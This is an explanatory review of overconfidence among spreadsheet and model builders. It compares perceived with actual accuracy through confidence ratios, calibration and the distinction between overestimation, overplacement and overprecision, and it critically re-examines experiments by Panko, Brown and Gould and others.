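# Overconfidence in professional modellers: comparing perceived with actual accuracy through a confidence ratio

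## What it means for a modeller to be overconfident

A person is overconfident when they think that an answer, a skill or a piece of work is better than it turns out to be. Psychologists have mostly studied overconfidence with quiz questions, but it matters wherever people rely on work they cannot easily check, including modelling. A modeller builds something that turns inputs into an answer or a forecast, such as a spreadsheet that projects a firm's income, a simulation of a loaded beam or a statistical model of an epidemic. Other people then act on the output.

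Perceived accuracy is how accurate a modeller believes their work is, and actual accuracy is how accurate it proves when checked against a correct solution or a measured outcome. The confidence ratio is perceived accuracy divided by actual accuracy. In *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk*, Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2004) proposed this ratio for people who build spreadsheets. The two known experiments that used it tested students, so evidence on working professionals has to come from studies that measured confidence in other ways.

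Overconfidence does harm mainly by making modellers check their work less. Software teams usually spend about a third of their effort finding and fixing errors after the code is written, whereas spreadsheet developers rarely test at all. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, suspects that overconfidence is the reason. Modellers who search for errors must decide when to stop, and those who already believe their work is right will stop early. Thorne and colleagues likewise expect overconfident modellers to skip testing and never question the model.

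The habit is also self-reinforcing, because a developer who skips the tests finishes sooner, avoids a tedious job, and seldom discovers the hidden error in time to learn from it. Catching a few mistakes along the way may even make the developer more overconfident. Panko compares this to a ship-handling simulation in which skilled watch officers repeatedly came too close to other vessels, avoided them, and became more confident as a result. This account is plausible, though he concedes that earlier research had not directly shown that lowering people's confidence lowers their error rate.

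Perceived and actual accuracy must be measured in the same unit, such as the formula cell or the whole spreadsheet, before they can be compared. In the laboratory experiments that Panko reviews, at least one percent of formula cells contained errors that the builders had not corrected. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 formulas and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that the whole sheet is free of error is then about 37% (0.99^100). A modeller could correctly believe that nearly all the formulas are right and wrongly conclude that the sheet is probably right too. A study that asks modellers about the sheet but scores the cells, or the reverse, will therefore overstate or hide their overconfidence.

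### Asking modellers how accurate they think they are

Researchers have three common ways of getting at perceived accuracy. The simplest is a rating scale: the modeller ticks a point between, say, "not confident" and "very confident". People answer such questions easily, but the answers are hard to interpret. In one early experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers the average answer was "quite confident", and Panko points out that this was only a four on a scale of five, which might mean moderate confidence. No fact about a spreadsheet corresponds to a four. A researcher who wants to compare the rating with actual accuracy must first convert one of them into the units of the other, and the result depends on the conversion. (The 2004 version of the confidence ratio starts from ratings of this kind.)

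Asking modellers for a probability avoids the conversion. The researcher can ask for the chance that the model is right or, as Panko did, for the chance that it contains an error, which is the modeller's expected error probability. If a group of modellers puts this at 20% on average and half of their models contain errors, they have underestimated their error rate by 30 percentage points.

The third method suits models whose output is a number. The modeller gives a low and a high value and states the chance that the truth lies between them. The hit rate is the share of many such intervals that contain the true value. It should be about 90% for 90% intervals, but it is usually lower. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities*. Many of these experiments asked for 98% intervals, so 2% of the true values should have fallen outside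 the limits, but 20 to 50% did. The review also notes that the line between questions about quantities and questions about propositions is somewhat arbitrary, since a quantity can always be reworded as a proposition. For example, "What will the bridge cost?" can become "Will the bridge cost more than 50 million?"

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" covers three different mistakes, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating them as one. Moore and Healy (2008) set out the standard distinction in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*.

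Overestimation means thinking that one performed better than one did. If an analyst builds ten cost models and believes eight are right when only five are, she has overestimated her work by three models.

Overplacement means thinking that one is better than others to a degree that the facts do not support. The last part of the definition matters, because some people really are better. Moore and Healy therefore take the advantage a person believes she has over someone else and subtract the advantage she really has:

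overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

If the analyst thinks she got eight models right and a colleague got six, but an audit finds that they each got seven, her overplacement is 2 − 0 = 2. If the audit had found eight and six, her overplacement would be zero, even if she sounded boastful.

Overprecision means being too sure that one's answer is right. If a forecaster gives a 90% interval for electricity demand in each of twenty months, and only eleven of the intervals contain the true figure, he has drawn them too narrowly. He is overprecise even if his central estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, and even if he thinks he is the worst forecaster among his colleagues.

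Moore and Healy found that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. Roughly three quarters of the overestimation studies asked people how likely they were to have got a particular item right, which makes overestimation impossible to tell apart from overprecision. A modeller who is 95% confident in a faulty spreadsheet may be overrating her own performance or may be too certain of what she knows. Researchers can separate the two by asking about a whole set, such as how many of ten models are right and how sure the modeller is of that count. Someone who is certain that only three of her models are right, when six are, has both underestimated her performance and been overprecise about it.

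Researchers disagree about whether the three mistakes tend to occur together in the same people. Moore and Healy conclude that the three are "conceptually and empirically distinct", and they found no significant link between any of them and the personality and ability measures they collected. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), however, report in *Individual differences in overconfidence* that the three share a common core, which is stable over time and correlated with traits such as narcissism. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lawson and colleagues compare individuals, and find that people who make one of the mistakes more than their peers tend to make the others more too. A group's average can still show one mistake without another, and this distinction matters most when reading a study of modellers. On hard tasks, groups usually overestimate their performance without overplacing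 themselves.

### Calibration

When people state probabilities, the usual test of their confidence is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Lichtenstein and colleagues define it using the example of all the occasions on which a person said "80%". The person is well calibrated at that level if 80% of those statements turn out true in the long run, overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. A single miss doesn't show that a modeller is overconfident, since a modeller who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five.

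To draw a calibration curve, the researcher groups statements by the probability attached to them, works out the share of each group that proved right, and plots that share against the stated probability. A common summary of the curve is the average squared gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose a modeller gave 50 of her models a 90% chance of being right, and 35 were (70%). She gave another 50 a 60% chance, and 25 were right (50%). The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04 and 0.01, and the average is 0.025. Perfect calibration would give zero.

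This summary has two limitations. Squaring removes the sign, so an underconfident modeller can also score 0.025, and a researcher who wants to know the direction of the error needs another measure. A modeller can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 60% of her models are right and she says "60%" of every one, she is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which models to distrust. The ability to tell good models from bad is called resolution, and researchers score it separately.

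Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn against pooling data carelessly. Calibration is a property of an individual, but experimenters often pool answers from many people who each answered a few questions. If those few questions happen to be deceptive, nobody can appear well calibrated. The same problem could arise in spreadsheet experiments, where building even one model takes a long time and a whole class may work on a single problem.

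### Hard tasks and easy ones

How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how hard the task is, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. In the laboratory studies that Panko summarises, accuracy fell as the tasks got harder while confidence fell only slightly, so the gap between them grew. On easy tasks the gap shrinks and may reverse. In an experiment described in Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people did something close to a modeller's work. They read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but their average confidence was 65%. Across several such studies, overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance and diminished as accuracy rose towards 80%. Panko reasons that spreadsheet building must be a hard task, because audits and experiments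 find errors in so many spreadsheets, and that we should therefore expect a good deal of overconfidence in it.

It would be natural to suppose that people who overrate their work on hard tasks also think themselves better than everyone else. The reverse is the usual finding. Moore and Healy explain why with an argument about information that requires no vanity at all. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. When knowledge is poor, a sensible estimate stays near whatever one expected beforehand:

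estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression of how it went

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the less one trusts the impression.

A modeller might expect to get five out of ten tasks right but get only one, as do all her colleagues, because the tasks are much harder than she expected. She senses that she did badly and, with a weight of one quarter on her prior expectation, guesses that she got two. She knows less about how her colleagues did, so she puts a weight of one half on her prior expectation and guesses that they got three. She has overestimated her own score by one and also wrongly believes that she did worse than the others. If the tasks had been easy and everyone had got nine, the same weights would have her guess eight for herself and seven for her colleagues. She would then underestimate her own score but overplace herself, wrongly believing that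 she did better than the others.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and was paid for accurate guesses about their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The figures below are averages from after the quiz, before anyone had seen the answers.

| Quiz difficulty | Actual own score | Believed own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
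|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The hit rate rose as participants learned more, from 55.1% before they had seen the quiz to 85.6% after they had taken it, but it was still too low. Moore and Healy admit that the theory does not explain this.

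It is uncertain how far the argument applies to modelling. It assumes that people's impressions of their own performance are noisy but right on average. People usually notice when they cannot answer a trivia question, but a spreadsheet with a wrong formula still produces a tidy column of figures, and its builder may not realise that anything went wrong. A task can therefore have a high error rate without feeling hard to the person doing it. Panko's students fit this account better than they fit the theory. Most of those who worked alone made errors, yet they thought that others working alone would do worse than they had.

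### The ratio and the difference score

Two simple measures show whether a modeller was overconfident or underconfident, which the squared summary of calibration does not. The confidence ratio is perceived accuracy divided by actual accuracy. The difference score is perceived accuracy minus actual accuracy, in percentage points. Suppose a modeller expects nine of her ten models to be right and six are. Her perceived accuracy is 90% and her actual accuracy is 60%, so the ratio is 90/60 = 1.5 and the difference is 30 points. A ratio above 1 or a positive difference means that a modeller was overconfident, and a ratio below 1 or a negative difference means that she was underconfident.

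In this example both measures capture overestimation, because she said how many models were right and someone checked the count. They don't measure whether she thinks her colleagues do worse. The ratio would still be 1.5 if she had instead given each model a 90% chance of being right, but then Moore and Healy's objection to item-by-item questions would apply, and part of the excess might be overprecision.

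## Experienced spreadsheet developers and the errors they missed

The most cited evidence of overconfidence in working modellers comes from nine IBM employees. Brown and Gould (1987), in *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets*, had each of them build three spreadsheets from word problems, 27 in all. The nine had one to five years' experience, according to Kruck and Sheetz, in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*, and thought the problems simpler than the spreadsheets they built at work. Most spent little time planning, and all nine made at least one error. Yet when asked how confident they were in their spreadsheets' accuracy, they answered "quite confident" on average, the four out of five discussed above.

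### Why the share of faulty spreadsheets is 63% or 44%

Kruck and Sheetz report that 44% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, whereas Panko gives 63%. Both figures are right. Panko (2016) explains in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that only the higher one includes omission errors. A developer makes an omission error by leaving out something the problem calls for, such as a cost in a budget. The percentages correspond to 12 and 17 spreadsheets, so five of the 27 were faulty only because something was missing.

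The higher figure is better for judging confidence, because the developers rated the accuracy of their spreadsheets, and a budget that leaves out a cost gives the wrong total even if its formulas work. The lower figure also has some merit, because the wording of a test problem can provoke omissions that the same person might not make at work. This happened in an experiment by Panko and Sprague (1998), whose participants calculated the cost of building two types of wall. They read that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either type. Almost all the omissions came from people who forgot to multiply by the crew size, the number of days or the hours in a day. Omissions made up 53% of all the errors, compared with 31% in another of Panko's experiments that used a different problem.

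Nobody can turn "quite confident" into an exact percentage, but here a rough idea is enough. On the higher count of errors, only 10 of the 27 spreadsheets (37%) were right. The developers were therefore overconfident if the phrase meant anything better than a 37% chance of being right, and it is hard to read it as meaning less. On the lower count 15 were right (56%), and the phrase would have to mean somewhat better than even odds, which is likely but not certain. So the direction of the mistake is fairly safe. Its size is not, and nobody can work out a confidence ratio from this experiment without inventing a number for the developers' confidence. (Panko's own later experiments avoided the problem by asking for a probability.)

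The reported confidence figure also differs between accounts. Panko gives the developers' median answer as "very confident" in another of his papers, which AlTarawneh and Thorne (2017) quote in *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research*. Both accounts could be true, since a few less confident developers can pull an average below the median. But a reader who sees only the median will think the result is stronger than it is.

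*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) lists 17 errors that Brown and Gould observed. Eleven were formula mistakes that produced wrong numbers, three were typing mistakes and one was a rounding error. The other two, a misuse of cell protection and an error in logic, did not lead to wrong numbers. None of the 17 is described as an omission, so the list probably corresponds to the lower count.

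Nine people are a small sample, but all nine made errors, so one careless developer cannot account for the result. Brown and Gould suspected that 44% understated the problem, because their test problems were better defined than many real ones. However, a developer at work may have more time and a colleague who notices odd totals.

### What experience changes

Panko and Sprague also compared people with different amounts of experience, although all of them were students. The problem was fairly simple, but according to Kruck and Sheetz, 37% of the undergraduates' spreadsheets contained errors, as did 35% of those by MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and 24% of those by experienced MBA students. The difference between the undergraduates and the MBA students as a whole, who had errors in 30% of their spreadsheets, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Experience may still make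 a difference, and a fall from 35% to 24% would be valuable if it held up in a larger study.

An earlier experiment by Panko and Halverson (1996) suggests that people can become much more accurate and still make errors in most of their spreadsheets. Undergraduates made errors in 5.6% of their cells, while MBA students with an average of 630 hours' experience made errors in only 0.9%. Yet 57% of the MBA students' spreadsheets contained substantial errors, compared with 79% of the undergraduates'. The MBA students' experience was still limited, equivalent to only about four months of full-time spreadsheet work.

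Panko expects less from experience than that sixfold difference suggests. Drawing on research into human error in other kinds of work, he argues that error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months, and that novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people. Even with half the error rate, a large spreadsheet will probably contain an error. The average error rate in 14 laboratory studies was 3.9% of cells. If a developer's rate falls from 4% to 2%, the chance that a sheet with 100 independent formulas contains at least one error falls from about 98% to 87%.

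In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but on average the participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but found no more of the errors in formulas. Panko's summary that spreadsheet experience had no effect on how many errors people found is a little too strong, because the participants who knew both accounting and spreadsheets found the most errors in the least time.

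Panko also describes a study by Anderson (2004) in which experienced developers searched for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

These figures measure accuracy, not confidence. An experienced developer who knew she would find only about half the errors in a spreadsheet would be well calibrated. Working faster may make people feel more thorough than they are, in which case experience would make overconfidence worse. That is a guess, and testing it would mean asking novices and experts how many errors they thought they had missed.

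### Faulty spreadsheets are only half the comparison

Auditors have found errors in most of the business spreadsheets they examined closely. Panko pools six audits from 1995 to 2001, most of them commercial, in which auditors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94%. Quicker audits find errors in fewer spreadsheets. Cragg and King (1993) spent no more than two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets from ten companies and found errors in 25%, even though the spreadsheets had been through formal testing.

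The share of spreadsheets with errors also depends on what an auditor counts as an error. Davies and Ikin (1987) considered five of 19 business spreadsheets free of error, but only four had major errors, such as several exchange rates for the Australian dollar in the same period. The auditors classed the other ten as inadequate and likely to go wrong in use, partly because some consisted of numbers and formulas with no labels.

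Figures like these cannot show that spreadsheet developers are overconfident, although people often conclude this from them and Panko writes that every empirical study has found overconfidence. An audit that records only errors measures actual accuracy but not what the developers believed. If the developers of those 85 spreadsheets had put the chance of an error at 94%, they would have been perfectly calibrated as a group. That is hard to imagine, and Panko's earlier paper names Davies and Ikin's audit among the studies that found high confidence. But that confidence came from a rating scale, so it is as hard to interpret as Brown and Gould's "quite confident".

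Confidence can also be inferred from behaviour, but the evidence is ambiguous. Developers rarely test their spreadsheets. In an unpublished study that Panko describes, developers who were asked whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing typically replied that this would be crazy. They may have overrated their spreadsheets, or they may have had a fair idea of the risk of errors but thought that testing was not worth the trouble.

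Which is more reasonable depends on how much harm the errors do, and the evidence on that is thin and, according to Powell and colleagues, largely anecdotal. Errors changed the results by 1.2% in one audited spreadsheet and by 16% in another. Clermont and colleagues found errors in about 3% of the cells of three large spreadsheets, but no wrong results that might have seriously hurt the company. People Panko interviewed suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets had "serious" errors.

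Developers can be overconfident or underconfident depending on whether every error counts or only serious ones. Suppose that 94% of a firm's spreadsheets contain some error and 5% contain a serious one, and that the developers give each spreadsheet a 90% chance of being accurate. If they mean free of all errors, actual accuracy is 6%, and they are overconfident by 84 percentage points. If they mean free of serious errors, actual accuracy is 95%, and they are underconfident by five points. The 5% is only an impression from people in the trade, who might be overconfident too. Researchers studying overconfidence in modellers therefore have to tell them what counts as an error before asking how sure they are.

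### Why errors feel rare to the people who make them

Panko thinks errors seem rare to developers because of how attention works. People take in only a small part of what is in front of them and don't notice that they have missed the rest, just as they don't notice most of their own mistakes.

Quick, intuitive thinking adds to the problem because a wrong answer feels just like a right one, so a developer may feel sure of a wrong formula. Panko borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five cents, but those who answer ten feel as sure as if they had subtracted 800 from 1,000.

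Allwood (1984) watched people solve statistical problems and found that many of the errors they missed had aroused no suspicion in them. They caught other errors that they had not suspected, but only because they had paused to check their recent work for no particular reason.

Developers can remember only the errors they noticed. Suppose a developer makes ten errors, corrects six and misses four. As far as she can tell, she made six errors and fixed all of them. She could repeat the experience for years without learning that she misses four in ten. In the unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers often said they did not see how their spreadsheet could contain an error, since they had spent "so much time" testing it. They always added that everyone makes mistakes, but they could not think of an example in their own work.

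The explanation is persuasive and doesn't require developers to be vain or careless, but it rests mostly on general psychology and studies of other tasks. To test it directly, researchers could take developers of similar skill, show some of them the errors others had found in their work, and see whether they became less confident in their next spreadsheet than the rest did. If they stayed just as confident, something other than attention would have to explain why.

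A spreadsheet's appearance may add to its developer's overconfidence. Reithel and colleagues (1996) found that people placed the most trust in spreadsheets that were both long and well formatted. Length should have lowered their trust, since each extra formula is another chance of an error, and formatting doesn't affect whether the formulas are right. The study measured trust in spreadsheets that people were shown, not developers' confidence in their own work. But appearance may affect developers too, since they see the same tidy formatting and have usually spent hours producing it.

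### Self-rated skill and public failures

AlTarawneh and Thorne surveyed 17 neuroscience researchers at the University of Newcastle about their use of spreadsheets. None had certified training and more than two thirds had taught themselves, yet over three quarters rated their skill as intermediate or higher. AlTarawneh and Thorne treat this as a sign of overconfidence. However, they relied on a questionnaire and two interviews and did not check the researchers' spreadsheets, so the ratings cannot be compared with actual accuracy. Self-taught people who use spreadsheets regularly may well have intermediate skill. A rating of general skill also differs from confidence in a particular piece of work. Someone can consider herself an expert and still think her latest spreadsheet has an even chance of containing an error.

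Spreadsheet users normally rate themselves highly. In a much larger online survey by SERP (2015), a spreadsheet research project at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, about 93% of nearly 1,600 respondents described themselves as very experienced or as having extensive experience. Only 38% had received formal classroom training. The survey asked respondents only to classify their own experience, so their answers don't show overplacement, which is wrongly ranking oneself above others.

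Reports of spreadsheet disasters identify the error but usually not how confident the developer was. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 publicly reported failures from 1995 to 2026 and attributed 71 of them to mistakes in formulas, typing or moving data. In January 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out the minus sign in front of a $1.3 billion loss, and the fund had to cancel a dividend it had promised shareholders. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because of one wrongly entered date. These cases fit Panko's view that competent people keep making slips however careful they are.

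These cases can't show how often confident developers are wrong. Thorne and Collins did not code the cases for what the developers believed, and they warn that their collection is a public record, not a representative sample. It rarely includes errors caught in time or correct spreadsheets that their developers were very sure of. For the same reason, a rise in reported failures would not show that developers had become more overconfident.

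Not every case involved an overconfident modeller, either. In six, someone manipulated a spreadsheet on purpose. In another 12, hidden or embedded data caused the harm. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants through hidden rows in a file whose visible contents may have been accurate. At the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed correcting and made the correction informally. After they left, nobody made it, and in 2026 the horses ran about 37 metres less than the advertised distance.

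## Panko's experiments on estimating one's own chance of error

Brown and Gould's developers were "quite confident", but nobody knows what percentage they had in mind. Panko wanted to find out whether people who give high confidence ratings think errors are unlikely. So in two experiments he asked students to estimate the probability of an error, from 0% to 100%, instead of using a rating scale. He could then compare their average estimate with the share of spreadsheets that contained errors.

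### Working alone and in threes

Panko recruited 80 undergraduates majoring in management information systems. All had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. He left out accounting and finance students because they knew too much about the subject of the task. He picked 35 students at random to work alone and put the other 45 into 15 groups of three, with one computer per group.

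The students read a paragraph about a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. The paragraph gave the company's salaries, rent, unit costs, prices, expected sales and tax rate, and the students used it to build a two-year income statement. Afterwards they estimated the chance that they had made an error, and the share of other individuals and groups that had made one. The last column below gives the share of people whose estimate was lower than the actual error rate.

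| Who estimated | Whose errors | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Actual error rate | Estimates that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | Their own | 18% | 10% | 86% | 100% |
| Students working alone | Others working alone | 22% | 10% | 86% | 100% |
| Students working alone | Groups of three | 10% | 5% | 27% | 97% |
| Group members | Their own group's | 13% | 5% | 27% | 86% |
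| Group members | Students working alone | 33% | 25% | 86% | 100% |
| Group members | Other groups | 21% | 10% | 27% | 80% |

Students who worked alone underestimated their error rate by 68 percentage points, far too much to be explained by bad luck. These students thought errors were unlikely, which makes it more plausible that Brown and Gould's developers thought so too, although they had much more experience.

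The students were also hard to persuade. Panko showed one class the results, which amazed them. When he asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half did.

Groups of three made far fewer errors than people working alone, but they were no less confident, and if anything slightly more so. Their estimates of their own chance of error were closer to the truth because they made fewer errors.

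It is less certain that the groups were overconfident. Panko reports a highly significant gap between the 13% chance of error that group members expected and the 27% that occurred (four of 15 spreadsheets). But his test, which he calls "standard but imperfect", treats the 27% as exact despite the small sample. If every group had had a 13% chance of error, four or more of the 15 spreadsheets would still have been wrong about 12% of the time. The result for students working alone does not have this problem, because 30 of their 35 spreadsheets were wrong.

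The evidence for overplacement is weaker than for overestimation. Students working alone estimated their own chance of error at only four percentage points below that of others working alone, and the median estimates were the same.

### Where "80% to 100% overconfidence" comes from

Thorne and colleagues write that Panko found overconfidence that "ranged from 80% to 100%", and the figure is often repeated. It is the range of the last column in the table, which shows the share of students who gave too low an estimate, not how overconfident they were. The size of the mistake ranged from 6 to 68 percentage points.

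The 80% figure is especially misleading because it comes from group members' guesses about other groups, so it does not measure confidence in their own work. Their average guess was 21%, against a correct answer of 27%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Four in five still guessed too low, but a few large guesses raised the average.

The 100% also doesn't prove that every student working alone was overconfident. Panko compared each student's estimate with the 86% error rate of everyone who worked alone, so even the five who built correct spreadsheets count as overconfident. A very good student might have had a 50% chance of making an error. If she estimated 45%, she was nearly right, but she would still count towards the 100% because her estimate was below 86%.

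### Warning people before they start

Panko's other experiment tested whether people become less confident, and make fewer errors, if they know beforehand how often others have failed. Sixty similar students took part, but he excluded five because of missing answers or unreadable files. Each of the remaining 55 built two spreadsheets in random order. One was a harder version of the slow-cooker income statement, with a capital purchase added, and the other was the wall-building problem from his work with Sprague.

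Panko warned 28 of the students, in bold type in their instructions, that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the wall problem. The other 27 received no warning. All 55 students estimated their chance of error before starting and again after finishing. Panko treated a spreadsheet as correct if its final figures matched a standard solution. He did not try to count the errors in each spreadsheet, partly because three of those submitted for the income statement task did not resemble income statements.

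| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: expected error before building | 40% | 60% |
| Income statement: expected error after building | 30% | 52% |
| Income statement: actual error rate | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: expected error before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: expected error after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: actual error rate | 52% | 46% |
| Average of both: expected error before building | 37% | 56% |
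| Average of both: expected error after building | 31% | 43% |
| Average of both: actual error rate | 69% | 57% |

Before building their spreadsheets, the warned students put their chance of error at 56% on average, against 37% for the others, a significant difference (p = 0.008). They estimated 60% for the income statement and 53% for the wall, while the figures in the warning were 80% and 40%, so they did not simply copy them.

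After building their spreadsheets, warned students put their chance of error at 43% on average and unwarned students at 31%, a difference that was no longer significant (p = 0.070). Warned students were still much more doubtful about the income statement, but the effect of the warning almost disappeared on the wall problem. Perhaps the wall spreadsheet was so easy to build that they stopped believing the warning, though with 55 students this is only a guess.

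Panko concludes that both groups were still broadly overconfident, because 93% of the unwarned students and 75% of the warned ones got at least one of their two spreadsheets wrong, and neither group's average estimate came near those figures. This comparison is unfair because the students estimated the chance of error in one spreadsheet at a time, and the chance of getting at least one of two wrong is higher. The fair comparison is in the last row of the table. After building their spreadsheets, the unwarned students underestimated their error rate by 38 percentage points and the warned students by 14. Before building, the warned students were almost exactly right on average, although a little too confident about the income statement and not confident enough about the wall.

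So the warning improved calibration more than Panko recognised, but it also nearly gave the students the answer. Anyone who repeated the two figures would have averaged 60% and looked well calibrated without knowing anything about their own work. A modeller building something new at work has no such figure to repeat.

Both groups became more confident as they worked, as Panko expected of people who catch some of their errors. The change may be partly reasonable, because a student asked beforehand whether she will make an error may count the ones she expects to fix, and after fixing them she has some reason to think that fewer remain. But in both groups the later estimates were further from the truth than the earlier ones.

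Panko was surprised that the students in this experiment thought others would make fewer errors than they had themselves (23% against 31% without the warning, and 40% against 43% with it), whereas in the earlier experiment they had thought the opposite. Moore and Healy's argument that people rank themselves too low on hard tasks may explain this, since Panko had put back a capital purchase that most students in an earlier study could not handle. But the unwarned students also ranked themselves below others on the easier wall problem, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

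### Whether the warning reduced errors

Two of the 27 unwarned students (7%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with seven of the 28 warned students (25%). Panko points out that this is more than a threefold improvement, but it depends on very few people.

Panko describes the difference as significant at the 0.40 level, with z = 1.78. The 0.40 must be a misprint for 0.04, since his table of results has 0.040. The z value is the difference between two percentages divided by its standard error, and chance alone would produce a value of 1.78 or more in the predicted direction about 4% of the time.

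Panko's significance level of 0.04, like his others, counts only differences in the direction he predicted. Counting differences in either direction raises it to about 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.08 for the predicted direction and 0.14 for either direction. Neither task on its own shows a significant fall in errors. The warning may well have helped, but this experiment is too small to establish that it did.

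Panko later described the effect more modestly. He writes in *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* that the warning reduced errors "somewhat", and in *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* he calls the reduction "minimal". Even with the warning, three quarters of the students got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

Working in threes seems to have reduced errors far more. Groups had an error rate of 27% on the slow-cooker problem, against 86% for people working alone, and were no less confident. This matters for Panko's theory because it means that errors can fall a lot while confidence stays the same.

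### One cell and forty-two cells

Panko also asked the students in the warning experiment how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. Their average estimate was 12.5%, with almost no difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

If e is the chance of an error in one cell and N is the number of cells, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in the spreadsheet is

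E = 1 − (1 − e)^N

(Panko's paper has a plus sign inside the brackets. That would give a probability of about −140 for the income statement, so it is clearly a misprint, and his results come from the correct formula.)

The standard solution to the income statement has 42 cells. If each has an 87.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.875^42, or about 0.4%, so the chance of a faulty spreadsheet is 99.6%. For the wall problem, which has 25 cells, the chance of a faulty spreadsheet is 96.5%. Yet the same students put their chance of getting the income statement wrong at only 40% without the warning and 60% with it. Those answers correspond to error chances per cell of about 1.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

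The 12.5% estimate was much too pessimistic. The unwarned students got 85% of the income statements wrong, which under the same formula corresponds to an error in about 4.4% of cells, close to the 3.9% average in laboratory studies. They were therefore underconfident about individual cells, overestimating their chance of error nearly threefold, but overconfident about the whole spreadsheet, putting its chance of error at less than half the true value.

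Panko suggests that overconfidence may stem from poor intuition about probability. People seem not to realise how quickly small risks of error add up over a long series of calculations. If he is right, showing modellers the multiplication behind this would help more than telling them to be humbler about their skill.

The students' answers do not necessarily contradict each other, because errors can cluster. A 12.5% chance of error per cell fits a 40% chance of a faulty spreadsheet if the faulty ones have errors in about 31% of their cells, or 13 out of 42. It is hard to believe that the students had spreadsheets that bad in mind, but real errors do cluster to some extent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several formulas. The students may also have used 12.5% to mean little more than "small", as people have trouble with small probabilities. In that case, the mismatch arose because they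 never connected the two questions, not because they multiplied badly.

### Feedback and teaching

Warning people about others' failures is less effective than showing them their own. Panko thought the next step was to give people a series of spreadsheet tasks and, after each one, tell them in detail what they had got wrong. Justin Goo had tested feedback in spreadsheet development for a 2002 doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii. According to Panko, overconfidence fell somewhat, but errors did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

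Goo's result counts against the idea that people make errors because they are overconfident. Panko later put more emphasis on people's unawareness of their own errors, which he calls risk blindness. He cites a study of drivers approaching a blind bend, in which only those who did not know the road slowed down. If developers cannot see an error when they make it, doubting themselves can help only if it leads them to test the finished spreadsheet. Panko's experiment could not measure whether the warning made students more likely to test in future.

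Confidence may also do less harm in some people than in others. In another Hawaii dissertation, *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, Takaki (2005) compared highly confident people who differed in self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a task. Those with high self-efficacy made fewer errors. Takaki was comparing people, not testing a lesson or feedback, and the result does not show that self-efficacy prevents errors, since people who are good at spreadsheets have reason to believe in their ability. Takaki also asked some participants to think aloud as they worked, and saw little planning and very little testing.

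Teaching people how to build better spreadsheets seems to reduce errors much more than making them doubt themselves. Raković, Sakal and Vuković (2019), in *Improvement of Spreadsheet Quality through Reduction of End-User Overconfidence*, had economics students at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia solve the wall problem twice. Between the two attempts, 35 students heard a lecture on costly spreadsheet failures, types of error and good practice. Their share of correct spreadsheets rose from 31% to 83%. Among 24 students who did not hear the lecture, the share rose from 33% to 38%, or one more correct spreadsheet.

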